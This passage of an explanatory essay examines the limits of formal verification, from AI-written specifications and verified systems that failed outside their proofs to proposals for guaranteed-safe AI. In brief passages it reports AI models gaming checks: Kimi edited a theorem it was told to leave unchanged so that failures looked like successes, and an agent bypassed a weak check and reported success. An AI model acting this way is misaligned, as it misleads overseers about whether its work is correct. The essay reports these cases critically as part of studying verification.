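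Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate specifications for faithfulness, how much of the solution they gave away, and difficulty. Of 2,334 problems in a larger collection, 1,149 passed. Only 196 of the 677 problems from the source used in the first experiment passed, although some were rejected only because they were too easy. In the same kind of training on the filtered problems, the reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The thesis reports a later improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 31.1% is from a larger model that had four attempts at each problem instead of one. That model started at 5.4%.

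Huang and colleagues trained models to write specifications for fixed programs and gave no reward for a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false". In their experiments, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs weakened a model's specifications only slightly. They rejected 19.1% of wrong outputs, compared with 22.2% with that reward and 17.8% before training. A model that cannot change the program has fewer ways to exploit the reward, since its specification must at least be true of that program.

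The simplest protection is to prevent the model from changing the specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a training method from October, the model receives the specification and must return it unchanged. Such a rule needs enforcing because models don't always follow it. During the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it had been told to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it was supposed to prove, which made some of its failures look like successes. Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text. But a specification can be weak even if the model leaves it unchanged, as when Tan's model got its reward for the cowbell problem.

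## Verified systems that failed outside their specifications

The programs in CLEVER and Verina are short exercises that nobody depends on. Engineers have also proved much larger systems correct, mostly by hand, and others have since used, tested and attacked those systems for years. Almost all the failures they found came from something the specification omitted or assumed.

The specification of a large system describes the properties the system must have and the environment it runs in, such as the network, disk and processor. The proof's value depends on the accuracy of the description of the environment, called the world model.

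### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar stores data on several servers and is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Each has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

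The researchers read the code and the specifications and wrote test cases. They also used a fuzzer, a program that makes the network and file system misbehave in ways the operating system permits, for example by duplicating packets or cutting disk writes short. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in total:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
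| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success when the prover has crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's shim separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for those characters inside a client's text, so a client could hide a second command in the first. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, and a client could then read a reply without being able to read the message it answered.

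One bug arose in code that Verdi's tools generated from a verified function, which lists the entries that a lagging server has missed. The code ran out of memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered which entries the function returns, but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the limit came from the software that runs the function.

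The tool bugs could make a proof worthless. IronFleet's download included a prover that could not start because it was packaged with incompatible libraries. The build tool did not detect the resulting error message and reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted a contradiction. As with Lean's misleading check marks, the fault was in the surrounding software, not in the part that checks proofs.

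IronFleet's specification bug did not affect the running server. Clients resend a request if they get no answer, and the server recognized such duplicates, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since the application could remove duplicates itself. That is a reasonable design, but a programmer who expected the library to remove them could charge a customer twice.

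Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three systems and found none in how they implement their protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year in four widely used unverified systems, but those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals are not directly comparable. On a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, also objected that the verified systems should be compared with systems that received the same resources and other kinds of checking. The study did not make that comparison, but finding no protocol bugs in eight months is still impressive for protocols that are notoriously hard to implement.

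### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. Both sides compute a fresh session key from a shared secret and two random numbers. The phone then installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. Each packet also uses a nonce, a number that goes up by one every time and must never repeat under the same key.

Researchers had proved in 2005 that the session key stays secret, according to Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance. Slides from Vanhoef's conference talk of the same name add that others had proved the encryption protocol secure, and that nobody had found an attack in over a decade except guessing the password. Then Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, published in 2017, showed how an attacker within radio range could exploit the handshake:

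1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and replies with the fourth.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets the nonce to its starting value.
4. The phone encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used.

Reusing a nonce is dangerous because the encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the nonce. Suppose the stream is 0110 and the phone uses it to encrypt 1010 and later 0011. Each encrypted bit is 1 if the packet's bit and the stream's bit differ, so the results are 1100 and 0101. Combining these two in the same way cancels the stream and gives 1001, the same result as combining the original packets. An attacker who knows or guesses one packet can therefore work out the other without the key. According to a white paper also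 called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, an attacker can decrypt packets under every encryption method it discusses and inject packets under two of them.

Both proofs are still correct. The attacker never learns the session key, so the handshake keeps it secret as proved. The encryption is secure as long as no nonce repeats, and the attack makes nonces repeat. Neither proof covered the installation of the key, which happens after the two sides agree on it and before encryption begins. Nobody had proved that the phone would install each key only once.

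Vanhoef and Piessens based their first proposed countermeasures on intuition, and in 2018 they found variants of the attack that bypassed them. Other researchers then built a formal model of the whole protocol in which reusing a nonce can reveal the key. The attacks appear in this model when there are no countermeasures, but the researchers proved that the session key stays secret with certain improved countermeasures. This is the same property as in 2005, but proving it now rules out the attack because the model includes the consequences of reusing a nonce.

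### Testing CompCert beside ordinary compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler, and most of its translation steps come with a proof that they preserve the program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. If a program gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result.

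Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in the compiler LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Fonseca and colleagues put CompCert's share at 11 bugs, and Yang and colleagues describe three groups:

| Fault in CompCert | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the unverified front end, which reads the C text | 6 | Silently wrong programs |
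| A missing limit in the formal model of the PowerPC processor | 2 | Instructions that the next tool rejected |
| Crashes | "A handful" | No program |

One of the front-end bugs affected the comparison −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should evaluate to 1, but the compiled program returned 0. The front end had apparently treated −1 as unsigned, which turns it into a very large positive number.

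The PowerPC bugs came from the world model, in this case CompCert's model of the processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432. The model omitted the limit because the developers expected the assembler, which runs next, to catch such numbers, and it did, so nobody got a wrong program.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimizations, the steps that rewrite a program to make it faster, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time.

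This is good evidence that verification removed the bugs within its scope, because all the compilers faced the same kind of test. But Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so it could not have found bugs in how CompCert handles them.

### Where each proof stopped

A verified system can fail because its specification omits a required property, because its model of the world is wrong, or because unverified code at its boundary is faulty. In the first case, the specification is unfaithful to what was intended. In the other two, the formal model does not match reality.

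| | Missing property | Wrong world model | Unverified boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed systems | Carry out each request only once (IronFleet) | The network never loses or repeats a message (Chapar) | Code that reads clients' requests (Verdi) |
| Wi-Fi handshake | Install each key only once | No nonce ever repeats | The step between the handshake and the encryption |
| CompCert | None found | No limit on the size of a number | The front end |

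The columns overlap. Chapar's developers could have fixed their problem in the code, by making the shim resend lost messages and discard duplicates, or in the model, by proving the system correct for an unreliable network. They suggested both kinds of fix in their replies to the bug reports. The two Wi-Fi entries also describe the same gap, since a phone that installed each key only once would not have repeated a nonce.

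Bugs at the boundary are the easiest to find, because a test of the running system can trigger them. Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A property missing from the specification is harder to detect if the system has it anyway. No test of IronFleet's server would have revealed that its specification allowed duplicates, because the server handled duplicates correctly. The researchers had to break the server deliberately and see whether it still passed verification.

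### The defenders' reply

People who build verified systems argue that verification confines bugs to a small set of assumptions that can be listed, so reviewers know where to look. In the three distributed systems, the specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues add that a verified component can lack a proved property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching one. This protection is weaker if the same AI writes both the program and the specification.

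In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), a researcher at the company Cryspen, defends formal verification from experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code in a language called F*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, little more than 1% of the total, are unverified. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but bugs in the unverified C were more common. Bhargavan also lists other things users must trust, including F* itself, the compilers and the system libraries.

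Such a list is useful only if it is accurate. In February 2026, a dispute began over whether Cryspen's list was accurate. The dispute concerned libcrux, a newer library that includes two post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

### The libcrux dispute

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. The paper's current version lists nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. In one of the nine, which resembles the Wi-Fi problem, a 32-bit message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library then reuses its nonces.

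Bhargavan wrote on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) replied with three faults in the verification of ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum algorithms:

- The specification of a rounding step adds the wrong constant.
- The specification of encryption leaves out a conversion, so it adds numbers that are in two different representations.
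- A lemma asserts that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit into one bit.

The rounding step turns a d-bit number y into the nearest whole number to 3329·y / 2^d. To round to the nearest number, one adds half the divisor before dividing and discarding the remainder:

- Correct: (3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
- Specification: (3329·y + 1664) / 2^d

The number 1,664 is right for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329, and the author seems to have copied it from there. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of the correct result, 0.

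Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses (1, 4, 5, 10 and 11). This is true for the first four values, but for d = 11 the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. For example, both give 0 when y is 0. The specification is still wrong, but a few spot checks at d = 11 could have missed the error.

In both specification faults, the program that people run was correct, so it did not meet the faulty specification. The proofs would have failed, and somebody would have noticed, though Symbolic Software argues that even completed proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The mistakes survived because nobody had run the proofs. By default, the build system accepted the relevant modules without checking them, much as Lean accepts a "sorry", while the documentation listed them as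 verified.

This is one side's account. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen runs verification automatically and every change must pass it. Symbolic Software searched the code for the setting that turns on the full check and found that no automated process used it. If that is right, Bhargavan's claim that the verified code had no known bugs is true of the three programs, but two of the specifications were wrong and some of the code was not verified.

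A few days later, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three more faults, in the signature algorithm ML-DSA. Two were in the running code, which departed from the official standard, and Cryspen had fixed both by early March. The third was in the world model. To verify code that uses special processor instructions, the developers had written axioms describing what the instructions do, and one of them was wrong. A verifier accepts axioms without proof, so running the proofs would not necessarily have exposed the error, and the axioms have to be tested against the processor.

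Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differ greatly in how well they document what they have proved and in whether they run the proofs automatically. Users can ask about both practices before relying on a library.

### Audits of AI-written systems

AI agents now write verified systems, and the first audits have found failures in similar places. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proofs. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions. Even so, an encoder for a post-quantum algorithm was correct for only one of the algorithm's settings, and a key derivation procedure with some of its parts transposed passed every condition. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

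*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an audit of lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. The auditor removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early, then asked it to find bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed 105 million trials.

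It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One was in the archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it. A 156-byte archive could list a file size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would run out of memory trying to allocate space for the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. Computers normally store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after 2^64 − 1. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean up to at least 11 April 2026. A proof in Lean cannot rule out such a bug, because it assumes that the runtime works.

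The clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for its theorems than it seems. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no theorems proved about them. One of the main theorems, quoted on kirancodes.me, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, although they compress nothing. A user who wants smaller files has to rely on the project's other theorems about the compression format or compare the file sizes.

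## Designed artifacts and harms missing from the specification

Suppose someone asks an AI for a new coolant, drug or machine part, and the AI returns a design with a formal proof that it has every property on a list. The asker can usually list all the useful properties, such as strength or melting point, because they know what the thing is for. Listing all the harms is harder, because a physical object affects whatever it touches for as long as it exists, and nobody has a list of all the ways that can go badly. A specification of harms has no stopping point, unlike the specification of a sorting program, which a formalizer can finish because "in order, and a rearrangement of the input" leaves only one correct output.

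### Effects the model has no word for

The axioms of a world model use a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a model of a refrigerant has terms for boiling point, toxicity and flammability, but none for ozone. Its axioms cannot imply, even indirectly, that the refrigerant does not damage ozone. In any situation where all the axioms are true, we can add a new term, "damages ozone", that applies to the refrigerant. The axioms remain true because none of them uses that term, so no valid proof from them can exclude the damage.

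Adding an axiom can connect the new effect to the old vocabulary. If the gas can damage ozone only by escaping, and none escapes in the model, the damage is impossible. The same is true of every other harm that requires an escape, including harms nobody has thought of. But somebody has to supply the axiom, and it has to be true.

Unless the list of properties is complete, a proof that a design has them doesn't show that the design is safe. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, studied a similar difficulty in the 1970s and called it the qualification problem. A rowboat will carry people across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, the boat doesn't leak, and so on without end. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has been given. If a leak is later added to those facts, the program withdraws its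 conclusion that the boat will get across, whereas in ordinary logic new axioms never cancel a theorem.

"This coolant is harmless unless it is toxic, flammable or explosive" is an assumption of the same kind. A designer could add it as an axiom and prove that the coolant is harmless. The kernel would accept the proof, but the claim that the list is complete would depend on the designer's word. A harm missing from the list can take decades to appear, whereas people crossing a river discover a leak in their boat within minutes.

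### A refrigerant that met its requirements

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is an example, although chemists chose the substances and tested them by experiment, without AI design or formal proof.

Household refrigerators of the 1920s commonly used ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of these toxic gases sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a replacement with low toxicity, no flammability and a suitable boiling point. They found dichlorodifluoromethane, later called CFC-12, which boils at about −30 °C. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the gas and blew out a candle with it in front of an audience of chemists to show that it had low toxicity and did not burn.

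CFC-12 really did have the properties they wanted, and it made refrigerators much safer. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described what happens to the gas afterwards. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

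1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

A specification written in 1930 could have mentioned the ozone layer. Physicists had identified it before the First World War, and Sydney Chapman published a theory of how it forms in the same year as Midgley's demonstration. But nobody had a reason to mention the stratosphere in the requirements for a refrigerator, and nobody knew about the reaction with chlorine. A formal version would have had two gaps, one in the specification and one in the world model. Adding "does not damage the ozone layer" to the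 specification would have closed only the first, because the world model would still have lacked the reaction.

CFC-12 was safe in a kitchen largely because it is so unreactive, but this also contributed to the harm, since it lets CFC-12 survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

A corrected list can still be too short. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone as CFCs do, so they met the new requirement. But many are powerful greenhouse gases, as CFCs are, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too.

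### Who would write the harm specification?

Two proposals would apply formal proof to the physical world despite this difficulty. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI systems deliver proofs with their programs and designs, and that secure hardware run only when given a proof. For example, an AI for biochemical design would make only things with a proof of safety for humans.

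They divide the work on a verified program into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and proving it correct. They say people should still write the specification, with help from AI to make sure that "all desirable properties are fully specified". In 2023 they considered writing the program and proving it correct the hard tasks. They recommend starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, before attempting ones like "don't drive humanity extinct".

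Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts that a drug meets safety standards. But doctors in a clinical trial record what happens to the patients, so they can discover a side effect that nobody listed, whereas a proof covers only the effects in its theorem. Even a trial would not have revealed the ozone damage from refrigerants, since it happens far from anyone who uses a refrigerator.

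They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing short of a proof is enough. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. This inference holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. In general, the theorem guarantees only that an unprovable property fails in some situation compatible with the axioms, which need not be the actual one. In 1930, the lack of a proof that CFC-12 spares the ozone layer would have been a useful sign that the axioms left the question open, but only to someone who had thought to ask it.

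*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of methods. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violating the specification. The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7. At level 1, human judges use their intuitions, and at level 2, a black-box AI interprets instructions in ordinary language. The table applies the higher levels to a refrigerant.

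| Level | How people obtain the specification | A version for a refrigerant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | They write a few properties by hand | Not toxic and not flammable |
| 4 | They write the logic, and a neural network supplies the meaning of some human concepts | "Harms nobody", with a network deciding what counts as harm |
| 5 | AI writes the parts, and people audit them all | A long list of possible harms suggested by AI |
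| 6 | They write comprehensive properties by hand | A formal definition of harm to people and nature |
| 7 | Not explained | Everything people might want, in every context |

Midgley's requirements were at level 3. A good specification at level 6 would cover the ozone damage, because skin cancer is a harm under any reasonable definition. But the verifier would still need a world model that connects a leaking refrigerator to skin cancer, so a broader definition of harm moves the gap from the specification to the world model.

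Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, a requirement as open-ended as a complete list of harms. One of their examples, a system that screens DNA and other molecules before they are made, has a narrower world model covering "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". A model of what a molecule does inside the body would not cover the harm from CFC-12, which depletes the ozone layer.

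They also discuss learning specifications from human data, but warn that the data usually fit several specifications. A proxy for harm can also stop tracking harm once a strong optimizer targets it. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates differ. Comparing candidates would have exposed the ozone problem only if at least one covered it.

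Their most ambitious world models would come with proofs that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Physicists had the basic equations of quantum mechanics by 1930, and the refrigerant's chlorine reactions follow from them in principle. But to predict the harm, a modeller would also have had to include the stratosphere, sunlight and decades of leaks, and nobody designing a refrigerator had a reason to do so.

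### Safeguarded AI turns to cybersecurity

The British government's research agency ARIA set out to test these ideas with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the position paper, designed it. The original 2024 plan was to use AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

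Dalrymple later cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof.

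ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application. One reason, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By December 2026, the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on code in Android devices. It accepts further applications in quarterly batches.

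Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because software has a comparatively clear boundary. ARIA (2026) describes formal methods to applicants as proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification". Engineers can list a program's inputs and outputs in a way that nobody can for a gas, though the failures of verified systems show that these lists are often incomplete.

The change leaves the case of designed substances largely untested. The programme's revised thesis of May 2026 still lists medical devices, bioreactors and clinical trials as possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027. Ammann, the programme director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the aim is now to make society more resilient.

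Ammann writes in the thesis that as AI takes over the proofs, what people must trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She therefore wants tools that help people state what they want, including knowledge they have never put into words, and that reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases. In one of the earlier projects, a team from the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains in order to model those chains. Interviews like these can uncover harms that somebody in the field already knows about, but they could not have revealed in 1930 that chlorine from refrigerants damages the ozone layer, because refrigeration engineers did not know it yet.

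Ammann also gives an example of a harm specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This comparison would have counted in favour of CFC-12 in 1930, because doing nothing meant more deaths from ammonia and sulfur dioxide.

### Dickson's objections

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names two critiques as the most substantive. One is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which makes five objections:

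1. Proofs are about symbols. Any model of the physical world is an approximation, so a theorem about the model is not a guarantee about the world.
2. The most worrying threats are too complex to model. Predicting what a new virus does to people would take a simulation of the human body over years, but in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
3. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
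4. AI will not supply the missing science until it is so advanced that the safeguards come too late.
5. A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

In the other critique, a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about the effects of DNA would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

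Agustín Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of Safeguarded AI, replied that Dickson was wrong to describe the approach as a promise of zero failures, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. This defends Dalrymple and colleagues fairly, since they ask for quantified bounds. It works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible" and present this as a guaranteed solution.

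Both sides now accept the fifth objection. Ammann's thesis lists as an open problem how to give people who receive a proof good reason to believe that it applies to the system they actually have.

Dickson's second and third objections mainly concern predicting dangers that people already have in mind. They are good reasons to doubt a proof that a virus is harmless, but they don't cover what went wrong with CFC-12. A perfect simulation of a person breathing the gas in a kitchen would have correctly shown that it was safe. Dickson comes closer to that problem when he points out that a DNA sequence can do harm in many ways, for instance as the genome of a virus or through insertion into a human cell. Someone has to think of each way before a modeller can simulate it.

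### Four replies and the refrigerant

One option is to restrict proofs to narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with projects that don't need a complex specification, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in permitted locations. These guarantees would be valuable and are modest enough to be credible.

Midgley's requirements were also narrow, since they concerned only a gas in a refrigerator and the people nearby. But refrigerators leaked, and manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, where the user releases the gas on purpose. A narrow proof protects people only if something keeps the artifact within the domain the proof covers. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues also require that the system never leave the conditions under which the theory is accurate. For CFC-12, the equivalent would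 have been to prove that no gas ever escapes, which no manufacturer could have done.

A specification could list the effects an artifact is allowed to have instead of the harms it must not cause. The designer would then have to show that the artifact has no other effects. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss similar "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world.

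This reply works best for the refrigerant. Suppose a rule had required any gas that escapes to break down within a few months into substances already common in the air. CFC-12 doesn't break down that quickly, so no one could have proved that it met the requirement, and the rule would have stopped it without anyone knowing about chlorine and ozone. The rule works because it limits how long a substance lasts, and many different harms depend on that.

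It would also have had drawbacks. Ammonia, one of the gases that made refrigerators dangerous, might have passed, so people would still have needed the usual list of harms. They might have waited longer for a safe refrigerator. A list of permitted effects is also limited by the model's vocabulary, because "no other effects" can only mean no other effects that the model describes. If the model had no term for how long a gas lasts, the proof would not have covered the gas's persistence.

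A model can use conservative bounds, which allow more possibilities than the real world does. For instance, it can allow a person to behave in any of a large set of ways, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. If the set includes what actually happens, the guarantee holds even though the model is imprecise.

CFC-12 might well have passed even if a cautious chemist had assumed it was several times as toxic as the tests suggested. A wide margin on toxicity gives no protection against a harm that doesn't depend on toxicity. The chemist could instead have assumed that a gas in the upper atmosphere might do anything, but then no long-lived gas would pass. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that bounds can be both sound and informative. This objection is too sweeping, since engineers use such bounds for bridges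 and aircraft, but it is a reasonable worry about the effects of a new substance on the whole planet.

The same commenter likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can show that the model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* goes further and proposes models that agents keep correcting as they learn.

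 That 2026 proposal would have agents detect and measure departures from the specification as well as correct them.

Monitoring eventually helped with CFCs, but only after industry had been making them for about forty years, and the measurements alone did not reveal the harm. In the early 1970s, James Lovelock measured one of these gases, CFC-11, in the air far from any factory. He saw no conceivable hazard in it, but his measurements led Rowland to ask what became of the gas.

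*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, derives bounds on the probability that an action violates a given safety specification when the true hypothesis about the world is unknown. The method searches for a hypothesis that is plausible given the data and pessimistic about the action, rather than relying on one best guess. A guardrail blocks the action if that hypothesis predicts too much risk.

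As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a chemist in 1930 thinks there is a 95% chance that an escaped gas soon breaks down, a 4% chance that it builds up harmlessly, and a 1% chance that it builds up and does serious damage. A guardrail that considers every hypothesis with a probability of at least 1% would block the gas, but would allow it if the threshold were 2%.

This improves on a single model because the chemist doesn't have to know the mechanism; a vague suspicion that a long-lived gas might do damage somewhere is enough. But the bounds depend on the true hypothesis being among those considered, and the specification must count the result as a harm. If the chemist had never considered that the gas might build up, both guardrails would have allowed it. A guardrail that acts on every 1% suspicion would also block many harmless substances.

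### The risk that remains after a proof

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate how much a proof can achieve. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of causing a listed harm in a way that an accurate world model would predict, a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and a 3% chance of causing a harm that isn't on the list.

A valid proof that the design causes no listed harm removes the first term, because a listed harm can then occur only if the model is wrong. The other two remain:

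probability of harm ≤ probability of a wrong model + probability of an unlisted harm = 1% + 3% = 4%

The two chances don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of two events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The true risk may be below 4%, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

| Situation | Listed harm, model right | Model wrong | Unlisted harm | Upper bound |
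|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 10% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| Proof | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Proof, and a model ten times as reliable | 0% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% |
| Proof, and a search that halves the unlisted risk | 0% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The proof is well worth having because it lowers the bound from 14% to 4%. After that, a better proof checker would hardly help, and in this example searching for missing harms helps more than even a much better world model.

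The 3% is the hardest number to estimate, because it concerns harms that nobody has thought of. A regulator could look at how often similar products had unexpected effects, but some of those effects may not have appeared yet. The 1% also depends on how long people rely on the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee for n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1% a year, the guarantee for the 44 years from 1930 to 1974 would hold with probability at least 0.99^44, or about 64%. They therefore suggest approving systems for a limited time and verifying them again before renewal. Renewal would have helped with CFC-12 only if someone had added the stratosphere to the model in the meantime.

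The remaining risk matters more when an AI produces many designs. If 100 designs each carried the full 4% risk, four would cause harm on average, even if every design had a valid proof. The 3% may also be too low for designs that an AI finds by searching hard for the listed properties. A search for a gas that is harmless in the kitchen favours unreactive gases, which are the most likely to reach the stratosphere.

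## Cross-checking several formalizations of one question

An asker who cannot tell whether a formal statement leaves something out can have several formalizers translate the question and then compare their versions. If one formalizer forgets a condition, another may remember it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each formalizer translates the question without seeing the others' work.
2. For each pair of statements, a prover tries to show that each implies the other.
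3. The asker groups the statements that the prover has shown to be equivalent.
4. If all the statements fall into one group, people need to review only one of them. Otherwise, people work out how the groups differ and which of them, if any, is faithful.

A disagreement between two formalizations can reveal a missing condition. Erdős problem 7 asks whether there is a covering system whose moduli are odd, distinct and greater than 1. Suppose one formalizer states all three conditions and another forgets "greater than 1". The prover can easily show that the first statement implies the second, because a system that meets all three conditions also meets two of them. It will probably fail to prove the converse, because the second statement is trivially true and deriving the first from it would mean solving the open problem. The asker can then look for a covering system that the second statement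 allows and the first forbids. One example is the single class 0 mod 1, whose modulus of 1 shows which condition is missing.

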